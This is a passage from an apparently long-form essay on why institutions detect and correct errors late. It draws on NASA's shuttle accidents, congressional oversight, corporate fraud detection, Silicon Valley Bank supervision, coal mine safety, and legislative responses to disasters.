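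*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) found a similar division in the records of American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, both their own and other airlines', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger. This was an observational study of rare events, so it can't establish exactly what the airlines learned. But some improvement followed near misses, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that supervision catches errors only after shocks. Near-miss reporting systems are meant to extend this learning to the less obvious cases.

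An organisation that rarely has accidents has few events to learn from. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz suggest examining each event in detail, from several points of view, and working through what might have happened instead. But a single event can support opposite conclusions, and a group may agree on the wrong one. When a pilot narrowly avoids a collision, for example, that is evidence both that collisions are a danger and that pilots can avoid them.

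NASA examined the O-rings in detail, so more analysis of the same kind might not have been enough. Asking what had prevented a disaster each time would have been more useful. A near miss is fairly reassuring if a barrier of known reliability worked as designed, but not if the outcome depended on where a jet of gas happened to strike.

### Pressure towards an invisible boundary

Misjudged near misses explain why a standard might slip, but not why it keeps moving in one direction. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a reason in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictures an organisation's possible ways of working as a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, has more work than its people can manage if it crosses the second, and causes accidents if it crosses the third.

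People constantly try small variations in how they work. Managers favour those that save money, and workers favour those that save effort. Both preferences tend to move work closer to an accident, even if nobody wants to take more risk. People can easily notice the savings each day, but they usually can't easily tell how close they are to an accident, especially when there are several layers of protection. A mechanic who skips an inspection may see no ill effect because a colleague would catch the fault, but that colleague may be skipping a different check for the same reason.

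Campaigns urging people to be careful make practice safer for a while, but the pressures that made it less safe remain. Rasmussen therefore wanted organisations to make the boundary of safe operation visible and to let people practise recovering when they get close to it.

The shuttle programme experienced the pressures Rasmussen describes. Delaying the next flight after the 2002 foam strike would have threatened a deadline for the International Space Station and kept the station's crew in orbit past a 180-day limit. Vaughan writes of a "culture of production", in which schedules could change in response to a clear threat but not an ambiguous one. Rasmussen's model by itself doesn't explain that difference, and it doesn't predict how quickly practice will drift or when fear of an accident will push it back. The model helps explain why drift might happen, but it isn't yet evidence that drift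 usually happens.

### How much of this is hindsight?

People who know how events turned out tend to think the outcome was predictable. In experiments published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff found that people who had learned the outcome of a historical event judged that outcome more likely, even when told to ignore what they knew. Readers of the O-ring record have the same problem, because they already know that Challenger was lost.

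Feynman compared the decisions to fly with damaged O-rings to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that only hindsight makes this comparison possible, because someone playing Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent, while NASA's managers didn't think it was. But the board was also judging in retrospect when it called the 2002 foam strike a "strong signal".

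Documents written before an accident partly address the problem of hindsight. In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that a failed joint could cost lives. To know how much attention such a memo deserved, we would also need to count equally alarming memos about parts that never failed. The Columbia board found no comparable record of growing concern about the foam, so the case that NASA should have foreseen the accident is weaker for Columbia than for Challenger.

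Collections of disasters have the same weakness. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) describes five catastrophes, including Challenger and a mine explosion in Nova Scotia, and argues that earlier incidents had given warning of each. But suppose organisations tolerate 1,000 deviations from their rules and 5 end in disaster. Investigators will find a tolerated deviation before every disaster, even though the other 995 deviations did not lead to one. Stopping work for every deviation could be very expensive and introduce risks of its own.

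Some deviation is also useful. Rasmussen pointed out that civil servants can go on strike by working to rule, because rule writers can't foresee every situation. A shuttle programme that strictly enforced the original debris requirement could not have kept flying with the same tank. Shuttles came back with an average of 143 marks on their tiles, and nearly all of that damage was survivable. NASA was right that the tiles could take more than the impact of a dropped penny, but it mistakenly treated survival as proof of how much more, without understanding why the foam came off or testing what a large piece would do to the edge of a wing.

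### Making drift a testable hypothesis

Vaughan sees similar gradual declines in standards in doping among athletes, the abuse of prisoners in Iraq and the collapse of Enron. A concept applied this widely needs a clear statement of what evidence would count against it. Cooke observed in 2003 that theories of organisational accidents had produced many case studies but few empirical tests.

A fair test would start with every anomaly in an organisation's records, including those it fixed and those that never mattered. Independent engineers would rate each one's danger from the technical evidence available at the time, without knowing what happened later. If the organisation is drifting, the test should show managers accepting an anomaly more readily the more often it has recurred without harm, and the increase should be larger than a calculation like the one for the 24 flights would justify.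 The accepted anomalies should also get worse over time on some physical measure, such as inches of erosion.

Other results would count against drift. If managers relax a standard only after new tests show that the part can tolerate the damage, they are learning. If accepted anomalies stay the same size for years, the original standard may just have been too strict. With physical measures, researchers can run the test without waiting for disasters, which are too rare within one organisation to compare statistically.

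Records alone might still mislead, because organisations tend to fix the easy problems first, so the anomalies that keep recurring may be the hardest to fix. Researchers could avoid this with an experiment in which two groups of reviewers get the same technical file, including the results of every past flight, but only one learns that earlier reviews approved the anomaly. If that group accepted the anomaly more often, the past approvals would be influencing its decisions beyond the technical evidence.

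## Why institutions act late on errors they know about

Before Challenger, NASA's managers had decided that the O-ring damage was acceptable. Other institutions agree that something is wrong but still take years to fix it. Sometimes they have good reasons to wait. According to one of the best-known arguments in political science, waiting for complaints can be a sensible way to supervise.

### Waiting for complaints

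McCubbins and Schwartz argued that the United States Congress had chosen to supervise government agencies by having its committees step in when someone complains. Congress gives citizens, companies and interest groups ways to challenge an agency, such as commenting on its proposed rules or suing it. Critics had accused Congress of neglecting its duty to supervise agencies because its committees rarely checked their work systematically.

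McCubbins and Schwartz assumed that legislators want credit from their supporters, and gave three reasons why they would prefer responding to complaints ("fire alarms") to checking an agency's decisions themselves ("police patrols"). A legislator on patrol spends hours on decisions that bother nobody, while one who answers a complaint can take credit for helping. A patrol also covers only a sample of an agency's decisions, so it misses many that hurt the legislator's supporters. Finally, complainants, agencies and courts supply most of the time and money that a fire alarm requires.

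Cameron and Gordon (2021), summarizing the argument in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, note that the threat of a complaint may also keep an agency in line. An agency that draws few complaints may therefore be behaving well because others are watching it, or it may be harming people who can't or don't complain.

### When no alarm sounds

Suppose one mistake by an agency costs a single company $1 million, and another costs a million households $2 each. The second mistake does twice as much damage, but only the company is likely to hire a lawyer. Poor or unpopular groups may lose a lot and still struggle to be heard. McCubbins and Schwartz answered that even disadvantaged groups often have organisations to speak for them. That helps people who know they have been harmed, but not a family that blames bad luck for an illness caused by its drinking water. In such cases, overseers may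 not learn of the problem until there is a disaster.

People also complain selectively. Cameron and Gordon give the example of students, who complain about a surprisingly low grade but not a surprisingly high one. An agency that pays benefits will likewise hear from people it wrongly refused but hardly ever from people it wrongly paid. Complaints therefore mainly correct wrongful refusals, and officials who want to avoid complaints have a reason to approve doubtful claims.

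Some complainants raise the alarm too often, and supervisors learn to ignore them. Others can't prove what they say. Cameron and Gordon analyze elections, where a challenger has a strong incentive to expose the incumbent's failings. They find that a challenger's alarms can be very informative, but only if voters can check them with almost no effort, because otherwise the incumbent can dismiss them as fake.

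Legislators still have to decide whether to act on a complaint, even when it is true and well documented. Hall and Miler (2008) observed that political scientists knew far less about those decisions than about the procedures that let people complain.

Having several supervisors may make action less likely. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard, 2009) models two committees that benefit from the same agency project but don't know how much of the project's cost the agency could have avoided. Either committee can pay for an audit, and both learn the result. Suppose an audit costs 10 and is worth 6 to each committee. The audit is worthwhile because together they would gain 12, but neither committee will pay 10 to gain 6, so the agency goes unaudited even though both committees want the same thing from it.

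Publicity can solve this problem. If the committee that pays for the audit also gets headlines worth 5 to it alone, its gain rises to 11 and it goes ahead. Dull subjects don't offer that reward. Better auditing methods may not help either, because they can give each committee more reason to leave the work to the other. Gailmard's model shows that neglect is possible, but not that it is usual. With other costs and benefits, the committees do as much checking as they should.

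### How frauds come to light

Employee fraud allows a rough comparison of alarms and patrols. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases that examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15% and management reviews 13%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and most of the others came from customers, vendors and anonymous sources.

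The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection, down from 18 months in the 2016 edition. A third of the frauds were detected within six months, and these had a median loss of $40,000. The 5% that lasted more than five years had a median loss of over $1.1 million.

Tips exposed nearly three times as many frauds as internal audits did, but the median duration was 12 months for both. Surveillance and monitoring caught frauds after a median of six months, while frauds that the organisation learned about from the police had lasted 24 months. Organisations with a hotline or another formal channel for tips detected frauds after 11 months, and those without one after 17, although organisations that set up hotlines may also be better run in other ways.

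These figures don't show that audits are a poor use of money. A company may have thousands of employees who could send a tip and only three auditors, and the prospect of an audit may deter frauds, which then never appear in the data. The cases also aren't a random sample, and the median duration excludes undetected frauds.

In ACFE's data, 80% of the victim organizations changed their controls after the fraud. More than half of the frauds had succeeded because a control was missing or someone overrode it. Managers may not have known about these weaknesses, or they may have known and decided that fixing them would cost too much. The data can't separate the two explanations, but better detection would help only if managers didn't know.

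### Why it can be cheapest to wait

Suppose a city's building code gradually falls behind the way people build, and officials know exactly how far behind it is. Each revision brings the code fully up to date, but it requires hearings, votes and retraining that cost the same however large the revision is.

Let the gap grow at rate *g*, so that *t* years after a revision it is *gt*. Suppose the gap does harm of *a* × gap² per year, so that a gap twice as wide does four times the harm. If the city revises the code every *T* years, the harm between two revisions adds up to *ag*²*T*³/3. Adding the fixed cost *K* of one revision and dividing by *T* gives the average yearly cost:

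*ag*²*T*²/3 + *K*/*T*

The first term rises as the city waits longer, and the second falls. The sum is lowest when 2*ag*²*T*/3 = *K*/*T*², which gives

*T* = (3*K*/(2*ag*²))^(1/3)

With *a* = *g* = 1, the cheapest interval is three years if *K* = 18 and six years if *K* = 144.

| Years between revisions | Average yearly cost if *K* = 18 | Average yearly cost if *K* = 144 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3 | 144.3 |
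| 3 | 9 | 51 |
| 6 | 15 | 36 |
| 9 | 29 | 43 |

The officials knew the size of the gap every day, though an outsider who saw years of inactivity followed by a sudden overhaul might conclude that they had not been paying attention. Institutions can therefore detect errors continuously and still make large, late corrections, which in this example are also the best policy.

Reforms come in lumps because each one has a fixed cost. If the cost of a revision depended only on how much it changed, officials would lose nothing by making tiny changes all the time. The squared harm matters less, because reforms would still come in lumps, every √(2*K*/(*ag*)) years, if harm were proportional to the gap. The model also assumes that the gap grows steadily and that each reform closes it completely. It leaves out the risk that a gap suddenly becomes disastrous, which is a reason to act sooner, and the chance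 to learn more by waiting, which is a reason to act later.

The people who decide wait longer when they bear the whole cost of reform but only part of the harm. If they bear an eighth of the harm, *a*/8 replaces *a* in the formula and the interval doubles, so with *K* = 18 they act every six years instead of every three. This minimizes their own yearly cost but raises the city's from 9 to 15. If they bear none of the harm, they never act.

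If an accident four years after the last reform makes the same officials answerable for all of the harm, they will reform at once, because a three-year interval is now best for them and the reform is a year overdue. The correction follows a shock even though the officials learned nothing about the gap from it.

Acting can also become easier without a shock. MacDonald and McGrath (2016), in *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy*, studied congressional hearings from 1946 to 2010 and found a burst of oversight when one party gained control of both Congress and the presidency after divided government. Committees then held as many oversight hearings as they did under divided government, when they could criticise an opposing president's agencies.

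MacDonald and McGrath argue that committees often know which agency decisions they dislike but can't get them reversed under an opposing president. In 1993, for example, Democrats in Congress could finally ask agencies run by their own party to undo decisions from 12 years of Republican presidents. On this account, the timing of hearings depends on elections, not on when committees notice problems. The study doesn't establish that the hearings changed policy, though, and a decision that one party wants to reverse isn't necessarily an error.

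### Budgets that barely move and then jump

Jones and Baumgartner looked at yearly percentage changes in categories of American government spending, adjusted for inflation. They found many tiny changes and a few huge ones, a pattern statisticians call high kurtosis, and they attribute it partly to officials' limited attention.

The reform model can produce high kurtosis without any limit on attention. Suppose each spending programme needs one more unit of money every year, and officials who know this adjust the budgets only every six years. Each programme's yearly changes are then five zeros and a six, repeated. These changes have a kurtosis of 4.2, compared with 3 for a bell curve. With adjustments every ten years, the kurtosis rises to 8.1.

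Kurtosis is high when large changes are rare compared with small ones, so it isn't a direct measure of delay. Adjustments made every three years come late and in large steps, but their kurtosis is only 1.5. A budget may also jump because the need for money has jumped. If a flood destroys a county's bridges, a huge increase in next year's road budget is a prompt correction.

Researchers therefore can't tell from the distribution of budget changes whether officials overlooked a problem, knew about it and waited, or responded immediately to something new. They need records of when officials found each problem, how serious it was at the time and what they did next. Bank supervisors keep such records, and they published many of them after one large failure.

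### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. It invested much of their money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money quickly if they doubted the bank. On 9 March 2023 they tried to withdraw more than the bank could raise, and it failed the next morning.

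The Federal Reserve (2023), which had supervised the bank with California's banking regulator, published a review of its own work seven weeks later, describing what supervisors knew and when.

| Date | What supervisors had found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Six weaknesses in the bank's preparations for withdrawals, including unrealistic stress tests and emergency funding plans | Told the bank to fix them, but postponed a decision on its rating |
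| May 2022 | An ineffective board, risk-management programme and internal audit | Gave the bank 90 days to respond |
| August 2022 | The same weaknesses | Cut its overall rating from "satisfactory" to "less than satisfactory" and planned an enforcement agreement |
| November 2022 | Faults in its modelling of interest-rate risk | Told the bank to fix them |
| December 2022 | Net withdrawals by clients of $49 billion so far that year | Sent a memo to senior Federal Reserve officials |
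| 10 March 2023 | 31 findings still unresolved | The enforcement agreement was still a draft |

The supervisors identified the bank's weak preparations for withdrawals 16 months before the run, so the main delay in fixing that problem came after they had found it. But they had not understood how much danger the bank was in. According to *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review, their August 2022 letter still described the bank's cash and saleable assets as sufficient. At the end of that month, the bank's own stress test showed it would be about $18 billion short within 30 days. Supervisors and managers treated this as an "operational" shortfall, meaning the bank had enough assets but had not arranged ways to turn them into cash fast enough.

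In October, the bank changed the assumptions in its stress test. This reduced the amount it appeared to need by about $13 billion without adding any cash. The supervisors knew about the change and planned to examine it in a review the following year.

Supervisors were slower still to appreciate the danger from rising interest rates. The bank had exceeded its own limit on one long-term measure of this risk for years. Supervisors did not formally criticise its modelling until 15 November 2022, after rates had been rising for months, in the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *2022 CAMELS Exam* (2022), a letter to the bank's chief executive. At least part of the delay therefore came before supervisors detected this risk.

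Several things delayed the supervisors after they found a problem. In late 2021, a new team considered downgrading the bank but decided it needed more evidence to overturn the "satisfactory" rating its predecessors had given only months earlier. Staff told the reviewers that since 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more proof before acting. The bank's profits and lack of losses also reassured them. The enforcement agreement then had to pass through several offices at the Federal Reserve and the California regulator. American Banker reports that work on it began in late August 2022 and that staff kept it open to allow for further examinations.

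In the reform model, proof and approvals are part of the fixed cost *K*. Keeping the draft open for more findings spreads that cost over a larger correction, which can be reasonable when a problem grows slowly and predictably. But at Silicon Valley Bank, the harm from waiting did not grow smoothly, because its customers could all leave within days.

A separate rule requires regulators to act without waiting for agreement on a case. They must take increasingly severe steps as a bank's capital falls, according to GAO, the audit office that serves Congress. But in August 2022 supervisors still rated the bank's capital satisfactory, and the bank had not yet sold the bonds that had lost value. An automatic trigger can remove the delay between detecting a problem and acting on it, but only if the measure it depends on changes early enough.

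The Federal Reserve's reviewers thought that in May 2022 supervisors could have limited the risks the bank took while it fixed its management, and that they could have ordered it that summer to raise more cash immediately. Supervisors did neither, though officials meeting in January 2023 expected to downgrade the bank for its interest-rate risk, according to *Additional Topics*, another chapter of the Federal Reserve's review.

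Supervisors contacted the bank more often and concentrated on finding it more collateral to borrow against only after it announced an emergency restructuring on 8 March. The bank had never tested borrowing from the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility and couldn't move its bonds there quickly. The public admission that supervisors had been too slow also came after the run. The Federal Reserve's inspector general recommended ways to improve the supervision of growing banks as they move into a stricter category, again after the run, and the Federal Reserve's Board agreed with the recommendations (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023).

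Some critics doubt that more forceful supervision would have been enough. According to testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), examiners had become distracted from the basic financial risks that bring banks down. The unresolved findings partly support this, since at least 13 of the 31 concern computer systems or data and only one is specifically about interest-rate risk. But distraction can't explain why six findings about the bank's ability to meet withdrawals remained open, because supervisors had raised all six in November 2021.

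The bank also appears to have corrected some problems gradually, resolving about 23 of the 54 findings the Federal Reserve issued to it from 2019 onwards. It is uncertain whether faster action on the other 31 would have saved it. The reviewers thought the run was so fast that better access to emergency funding might not have stopped the failure. It is also hard to judge how alarming 31 open findings were without knowing how many similar banks had as many and survived.

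### Change by small steps

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that officials can't work out every consequence of a complicated policy, so they do better to compare a few options close to the present one. He later added that a quick series of small changes can transform a policy faster than an occasional large reform. A programme that grows by 4% a year, for example, doubles in 18 years without a large change in any single year.

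Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen, in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), and James Mahoney and Thelen, in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), describe several ways institutions change greatly without a dramatic break. In *layering*, reformers add new rules to old ones. In *conversion*, people use existing rules for a new purpose. In *policy drift*, the rules stay the same, but their effects change because the world around them does. Mahoney and Thelen expect layering or policy drift where defenders of the old rules can block their replacement, and conversion where defenders are weaker and officials have room to interpret the rules.

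In terms of the reform model, layering avoids the large fixed effort of replacing a rule. Reformers who can't take on the fight over replacement may still be able to add an exception or a new benefit.

Congress expanded American Social Security in steps, for example, without any single disaster forcing it to act. The 1935 law provided pensions mainly for workers in commerce and industry and left out farm and domestic workers. Congress added benefits for dependants and survivors in 1939, brought in many farm and domestic workers in 1950, extended coverage to most self-employed farmers in 1954 and added disability insurance in 1956. Each law kept the basic scheme, and together they turned a pension for roughly half of the workforce into insurance for nearly all of it.

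These theories explain why institutions change, whether or not the change corrects an error. Policy drift often makes an institution worse, and conversion can too. MacDonald and McGrath cite research on the federal agency that enforces equal employment laws, where enforcement fell drastically under a Reagan appointee although neither the law nor the agency's formal rules had changed. The drop was also rather sudden, so conversion doesn't have to be gradual.

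Social Security benefits went through policy drift as well. Congress left the benefit formula almost unchanged from 1940 to 1950 while consumer prices rose by about 70%. Anyone who bought groceries could see the problem, but pensioners waited ten years for a law that raised benefits by an average of 77%. Each further increase needed a new vote until 1972, when Congress made increases automatic from 1975. That removed most of the effort each correction had required, whatever its size, and small yearly increases replaced large, irregular ones.

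The automatic formula had an error of its own, because it compensated future retirees twice for inflation. Congress corrected it in 1977.

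## What a shock changes and how long the change lasts

An accident can push officials into a reform they already knew was overdue, because they now have to answer for the harm. A shock also exposes the error that caused it, and it makes people look harder at other work, where they may find unrelated errors.

Suppose a bridge collapses because of a cracked beam. The collapse exposes that crack, and inspectors then check other bridges and find 30 more, some of them 20 years old. The legislature also pays for repairs to 200 bridges that engineers had listed as unsafe long before. The collapse revealed only 31 of these 231 dangerous bridges. Supervisors had detected the other 200 without any shock, and the collapse only made repairing them politically possible. Counting every repair as a discovery would therefore overstate what the collapse revealed.

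To separate the three effects, researchers need to know when each error began, was found and was fixed. Few records contain all three dates. The best evidence on the second effect, increased scrutiny, comes from an accounting scandal.

### The clients of Arthur Andersen

The energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. The scandal destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen, whose clients included about a fifth of large American public companies. Those companies had to find new auditors. Meanwhile, journalists, investors and short sellers (who profit when a share price falls) searched Andersen's client list for similar fraud.

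Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014), in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, used this scrutiny to estimate what share of frauds is normally detected. In their 2014 draft, they estimated that only a quarter come to light in normal times. They later raised the estimate to a third, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%.

Suppose 6% of companies are committing fraud, whoever audits them. If the extra scrutiny exposes every fraud among Andersen's former clients, 6% of those clients get caught. If 2% of other companies get caught over the same period, normal supervision must be catching a third of frauds.

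The final analysis covered 353 large former Andersen clients and 2,404 other large companies. Dyck and his colleagues counted only frauds that had begun before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Since these frauds were already under way, the new scrutiny couldn't have deterred anyone from starting them.

| What came to light | Cases | Estimated share normally detected |
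|---|---|---|
| Fraud revealed through an auditor | 21 | 29% |
| Accounts corrected for more than clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Lawsuits alleging securities fraud | 63 | 47% |
| Enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission | 59 | 52% |

The estimate that a third of corporate frauds are detected combines the first two measures, because new auditors had the best chance of exposing those problems. In the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, Dyck expresses the same result as three times as much detected fraud among former Andersen clients as among other companies.

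The method relies on two assumptions. The first is that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Before the scandal, detected fraud was no more common among them, but that is weak evidence because a lax auditor would leave more fraud undetected. Scores that predict manipulation from patterns in the accounts are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone catching it. Andersen's clients didn't score worse either, although other research found more aggressive accounting among the clients of its Houston office, which audited Enron.

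The second assumption, that the new scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients, can't be quite right, because about a quarter of the clients that moved to a new firm kept their audit partner, who moved with them. If scrutiny exposed only 80% of the frauds, normal supervision catches 27% instead of 33%. The Enron scandal probably also increased scrutiny of companies that Andersen had never audited, which would make the normal detection rate lower still.

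The error could also run in the opposite direction. A new auditor who is afraid of inheriting a scandal may demand corrections to borderline accounts that a calmer auditor would accept. In signal detection terms, the auditor's criterion has become looser, and some of the additional "frauds" are false alarms. In the example above, if a normal auditor would have found nothing to object to in a quarter of the exposed Andersen clients, the true rate of fraud would be 4.5% and normal supervision would be catching 44% of it. This possibility is hard to rule out because most of the measures don't require proof of intent.

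Between 2004 and 2006, the two groups had similar rates of detected fraud, so the effect of the scrutiny was no longer visible a few years later. The similar rates also suggest that the scrutiny found frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If it had only brought discoveries forward, the other companies should have had more frauds come to light in those years, as supervisors caught up.

The study is good evidence that a shock can lead supervisors to older errors, and that ordinary checking misses many frauds even when auditors review the accounts every year. Ordinary checking still catches a third of frauds, which is a substantial share. The study also shows that people could find many of the remaining frauds with their existing methods once they had enough reason to look.

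### What coal mines learn from deaths

Finding old errors doesn't guarantee that people will stop making new ones. After a Delta rocket failed in 1986, special teams inspected the wiring of existing boosters and found much to criticise, according to The Space Review. Engineers tested how chafing affects insulation and developed tools and procedures to protect the wires, but a similar failure happened twelve years later.

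Researchers need data on many accidents to learn how long their effects usually last. In *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, Peter Madsen (2009) studied fatal accidents in American coal mines from 1983 to 2006. His data covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents, according to BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety finds Crandall Canyon*.

A fatal accident reduced the chance of another at the same mine by about 85% over the next two years. The protection then faded, and about five years after the accident the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident reduced the chance of a fatal one by 7%, and only for a year.

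This is weaker support for the shock claim than it first appears, because an average mine has a fatal accident only once every 250 years, and minor accidents are far more common. Suppose a fatal accident cuts a mine's risk by 85% for two years and the effect then fades steadily to zero over three more. The mine avoids about three years' worth of risk, which is a 1.2% reduction over 250 years. If the mine also has one minor accident a year, and each has the average effect, its risk is 7% lower all the time. In this example, minor accidents reduce the mine's risk over the 250 years almost six times as much as the fatal accident does.

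Madsen's 85% figure also rests on few events. If the mines in the study had run only the average risk, there would have been seven or eight repeat accidents within two years of the 938 fatal ones, and an 85% reduction would leave about one. Both numbers are probably higher in reality, because mines that have had a fatal accident are probably larger or more dangerous than average, but repeats are still rare enough to make the exact percentage uncertain. The evidence that risk fell is more convincing, because if a first accident marks out dangerous mines, those mines should have had more accidents afterwards than others did.

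A fatal accident also seems to make other mines safer. BYU News reports that one fatal accident reduced the chance of another at any American mine by about 2.5% to 3%. That is tiny for any one mine, but with around 39 fatal accidents a year nationally, it amounts to about one fewer each year. The safety gain at the mine where the accident happened prevents only about one-eightieth of an accident in total. However, an effect as small as 2.5% is hard to separate from other safety improvements at the time. The effect on other mines grew after three or four years before tapering off, and Madsen thinks tighter regulation is probably why.

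Madsen couldn't tell from his data why protection at the original mine fades. He noted that 37% of mining employees leave their jobs each year. At that rate, if everyone were equally likely to leave, about 40% of those present at an accident would still be there after two years and 10% after five. He also described a death as a wake-up call that gets miners to follow existing safety procedures. If he is right, much of the protection comes from miners paying attention, which is easier to lose than a new ventilation system.

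Madsen recommended that investigators focus more on what happened and less on whom to punish. *Driven to Distraction* gives another reason to do this, arguing that failures blamed on human error absorb so much of an organisation's attention that little remains for other lessons. It also describes the evidence on whether organisations learn from failure as inconclusive, so the pattern in mines may not hold everywhere.

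### Rockets that fail and rockets that don't

Madsen and Desai (2010) studied whether the companies and government programmes that launch rockets into orbit learn more from failure or from success. They examined more than 4,600 launches by nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later, but successes did not bring a similar improvement.

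The lessons of failure also lasted longer. After a year, organisations still had 89% of the knowledge they had gained from a failure, compared with 34% of the knowledge from a success. If those rates stay constant, 56% of the knowledge from a failure remains after five years, compared with less than 1% of the knowledge from a success.

Madsen and Desai inferred this knowledge from launch outcomes, without testing engineers. They estimated how much weight each past launch should have in predicting whether the next one would fail, and how quickly that weight should shrink with time. A low figure for successes could mean that engineers forget what they did right. But engineers also learn little new from another success when nine launches in ten succeed.

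Rocket failures may produce durable lessons because they are hard to dismiss and investigators document them in detail. A new valve design or an extra test stays in place after the people who saw the explosion have left. After Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joint, which never caused the loss of another shuttle. But the broader lesson about not tolerating recurring damage faded, and damage from a foam strike destroyed Columbia 17 years later.

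Estimates of how long a shock's effects last may vary so much because some shocks lead people to fix a part, while others renew their attention. *Looks Fine to Me* reports weak evidence that programmers' extra scrutiny after a visible failure lasted for a single task. The gain in coal mines lasted for years, and a redesigned part can last as long as the machine.

### Swinging between safety and other goals

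If accidents make organisations careful and success makes them relax, one would expect them to alternate between the two states. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler developed this idea from the two shuttle accidents and then tested it on drug companies. They argue that a serious error shifts an organisation's attention to safety from goals such as innovation. As the effect of the error wears off, attention returns to those goals, which leads to new errors.

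UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) describes a study of 146 companies, 48 of which had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. Serious errors included withdrawing a drug for safety reasons, failing to get a new drug approved and having to add a prominent warning to a label. After an error, companies applied for fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles connected with new clinical trials, but these changes weakened over time.

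The pattern fits the theory, but it also has more ordinary explanations. A company whose drug was refused approval may need another trial before it can apply again, whether or not its managers have become more cautious. A company that has withdrawn a profitable drug has less money for inventing new ones. When the trial ends or the money returns, testing and patents would go back to normal even if no one had forgotten the shock. More testing also doesn't necessarily make drugs safer.

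An oscillation also requires more than one cycle. Eight years is long enough to see companies react to an error and settle down again, but it's short for seeing the same company repeat the cycle. It is therefore less certain that forgetting caused the next error than that the reaction weakened.

Liu and Triantis simulated such a cycle in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*. In their model, an error increases attention to safety. Attention then declines at a fixed rate, followed by knowledge, until errors become likely again. The simulation shows that these assumptions are enough to produce a repeating cycle. But Liu and Triantis used no new data and built the forgetting into the equations, so the simulation isn't evidence that organisations forget.

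Their model also implies that companies that pay more attention to safety have fewer errors and so accumulate less knowledge from them. These companies may need that knowledge less, but they depend more on practice, near misses and other people's accidents.

Some relaxation after a shock may be sensible. A company might react by testing so much that patients wait years for a useful drug. Returning to its old habits would then correct an overreaction. Polidoro told UT Austin News that neither goal is necessarily better and that companies have to compromise. Researchers can call the change "forgetting" only if they show that the organisation returned to a level of risk that was too high in the first place. The evidence on Madsen's mines meets that test better than the evidence on drug companies, because the mines' risk of a fatal accident rose again.

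### When disasters reach the legislature

The third effect of a shock, making reform feasible, is clearest in politics. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that reformers often have a solution ready and wait for a problem to attach it to. He called a crisis that draws attention to such a problem a *focusing event*.

Thomas Birkland defined the term precisely enough for it to be studied. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises his definition as covering events that are sudden and relatively rare, do harm or reveal possible future harm, and concentrate that harm on a particular place or group. Officials and the public must also learn of the event at almost the same time. This matters because officials then have no chance to deal with the problem quietly or prepare an explanation before people start asking questions.

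Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) reports that most focusing events changed which issues dominated discussion among the people who make policy on the subject. Interest groups often tried to use that attention or contain it. For instance, an environmental group may present an oil spill as proof that the whole industry is unsafe, while the company blames one careless captain.

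DeLeo and colleagues note that many disasters never produce a serious push for new policy, and that a single event is usually less effective than experience accumulated over several. School shootings get a great deal of attention but often don't change policy, because each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem.

The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 helped Congress pass the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 after years of deadlock. The act substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to spills. Legislators already knew that tankers could spill oil, but the disaster made it harder to keep blocking a decision.

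Even a new law doesn't prove that anyone learned from the disaster. DeLeo and colleagues point out that many laws passed after disasters just put more money into existing programmes without examining whether those programmes work. Legislators also have to act while the public is still paying attention, which favours ideas already drafted.

*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) compared American states that had a mass shooting with other states, before and after the shooting. Legislators in the affected state introduced 15% more firearms bills in the following year. Shootings that received more media coverage had larger effects. The researchers explain in The Conversation that mass shootings account for less than 1% of American gun deaths but influence legislators more than other homicides do.

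The researchers found more than 20,000 gun bills and nearly 3,200 new laws, so only about one bill in six passed. In states where Republicans controlled the legislature, laws that loosened gun restrictions became much more common after a mass shooting. Where Democrats controlled it, there was no statistically significant change in the laws enacted.

Whether either response corrected an error depends on what caused the deaths and what would prevent more, and legislators disagree about both. Someone who thinks armed citizens stop attackers will see looser laws as the correction. The shock led to more legislation, but the party in power decided its direction. Counting new laws after a shock therefore overstates how much supervisors have corrected.

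### Are laws passed in a crisis badly made?
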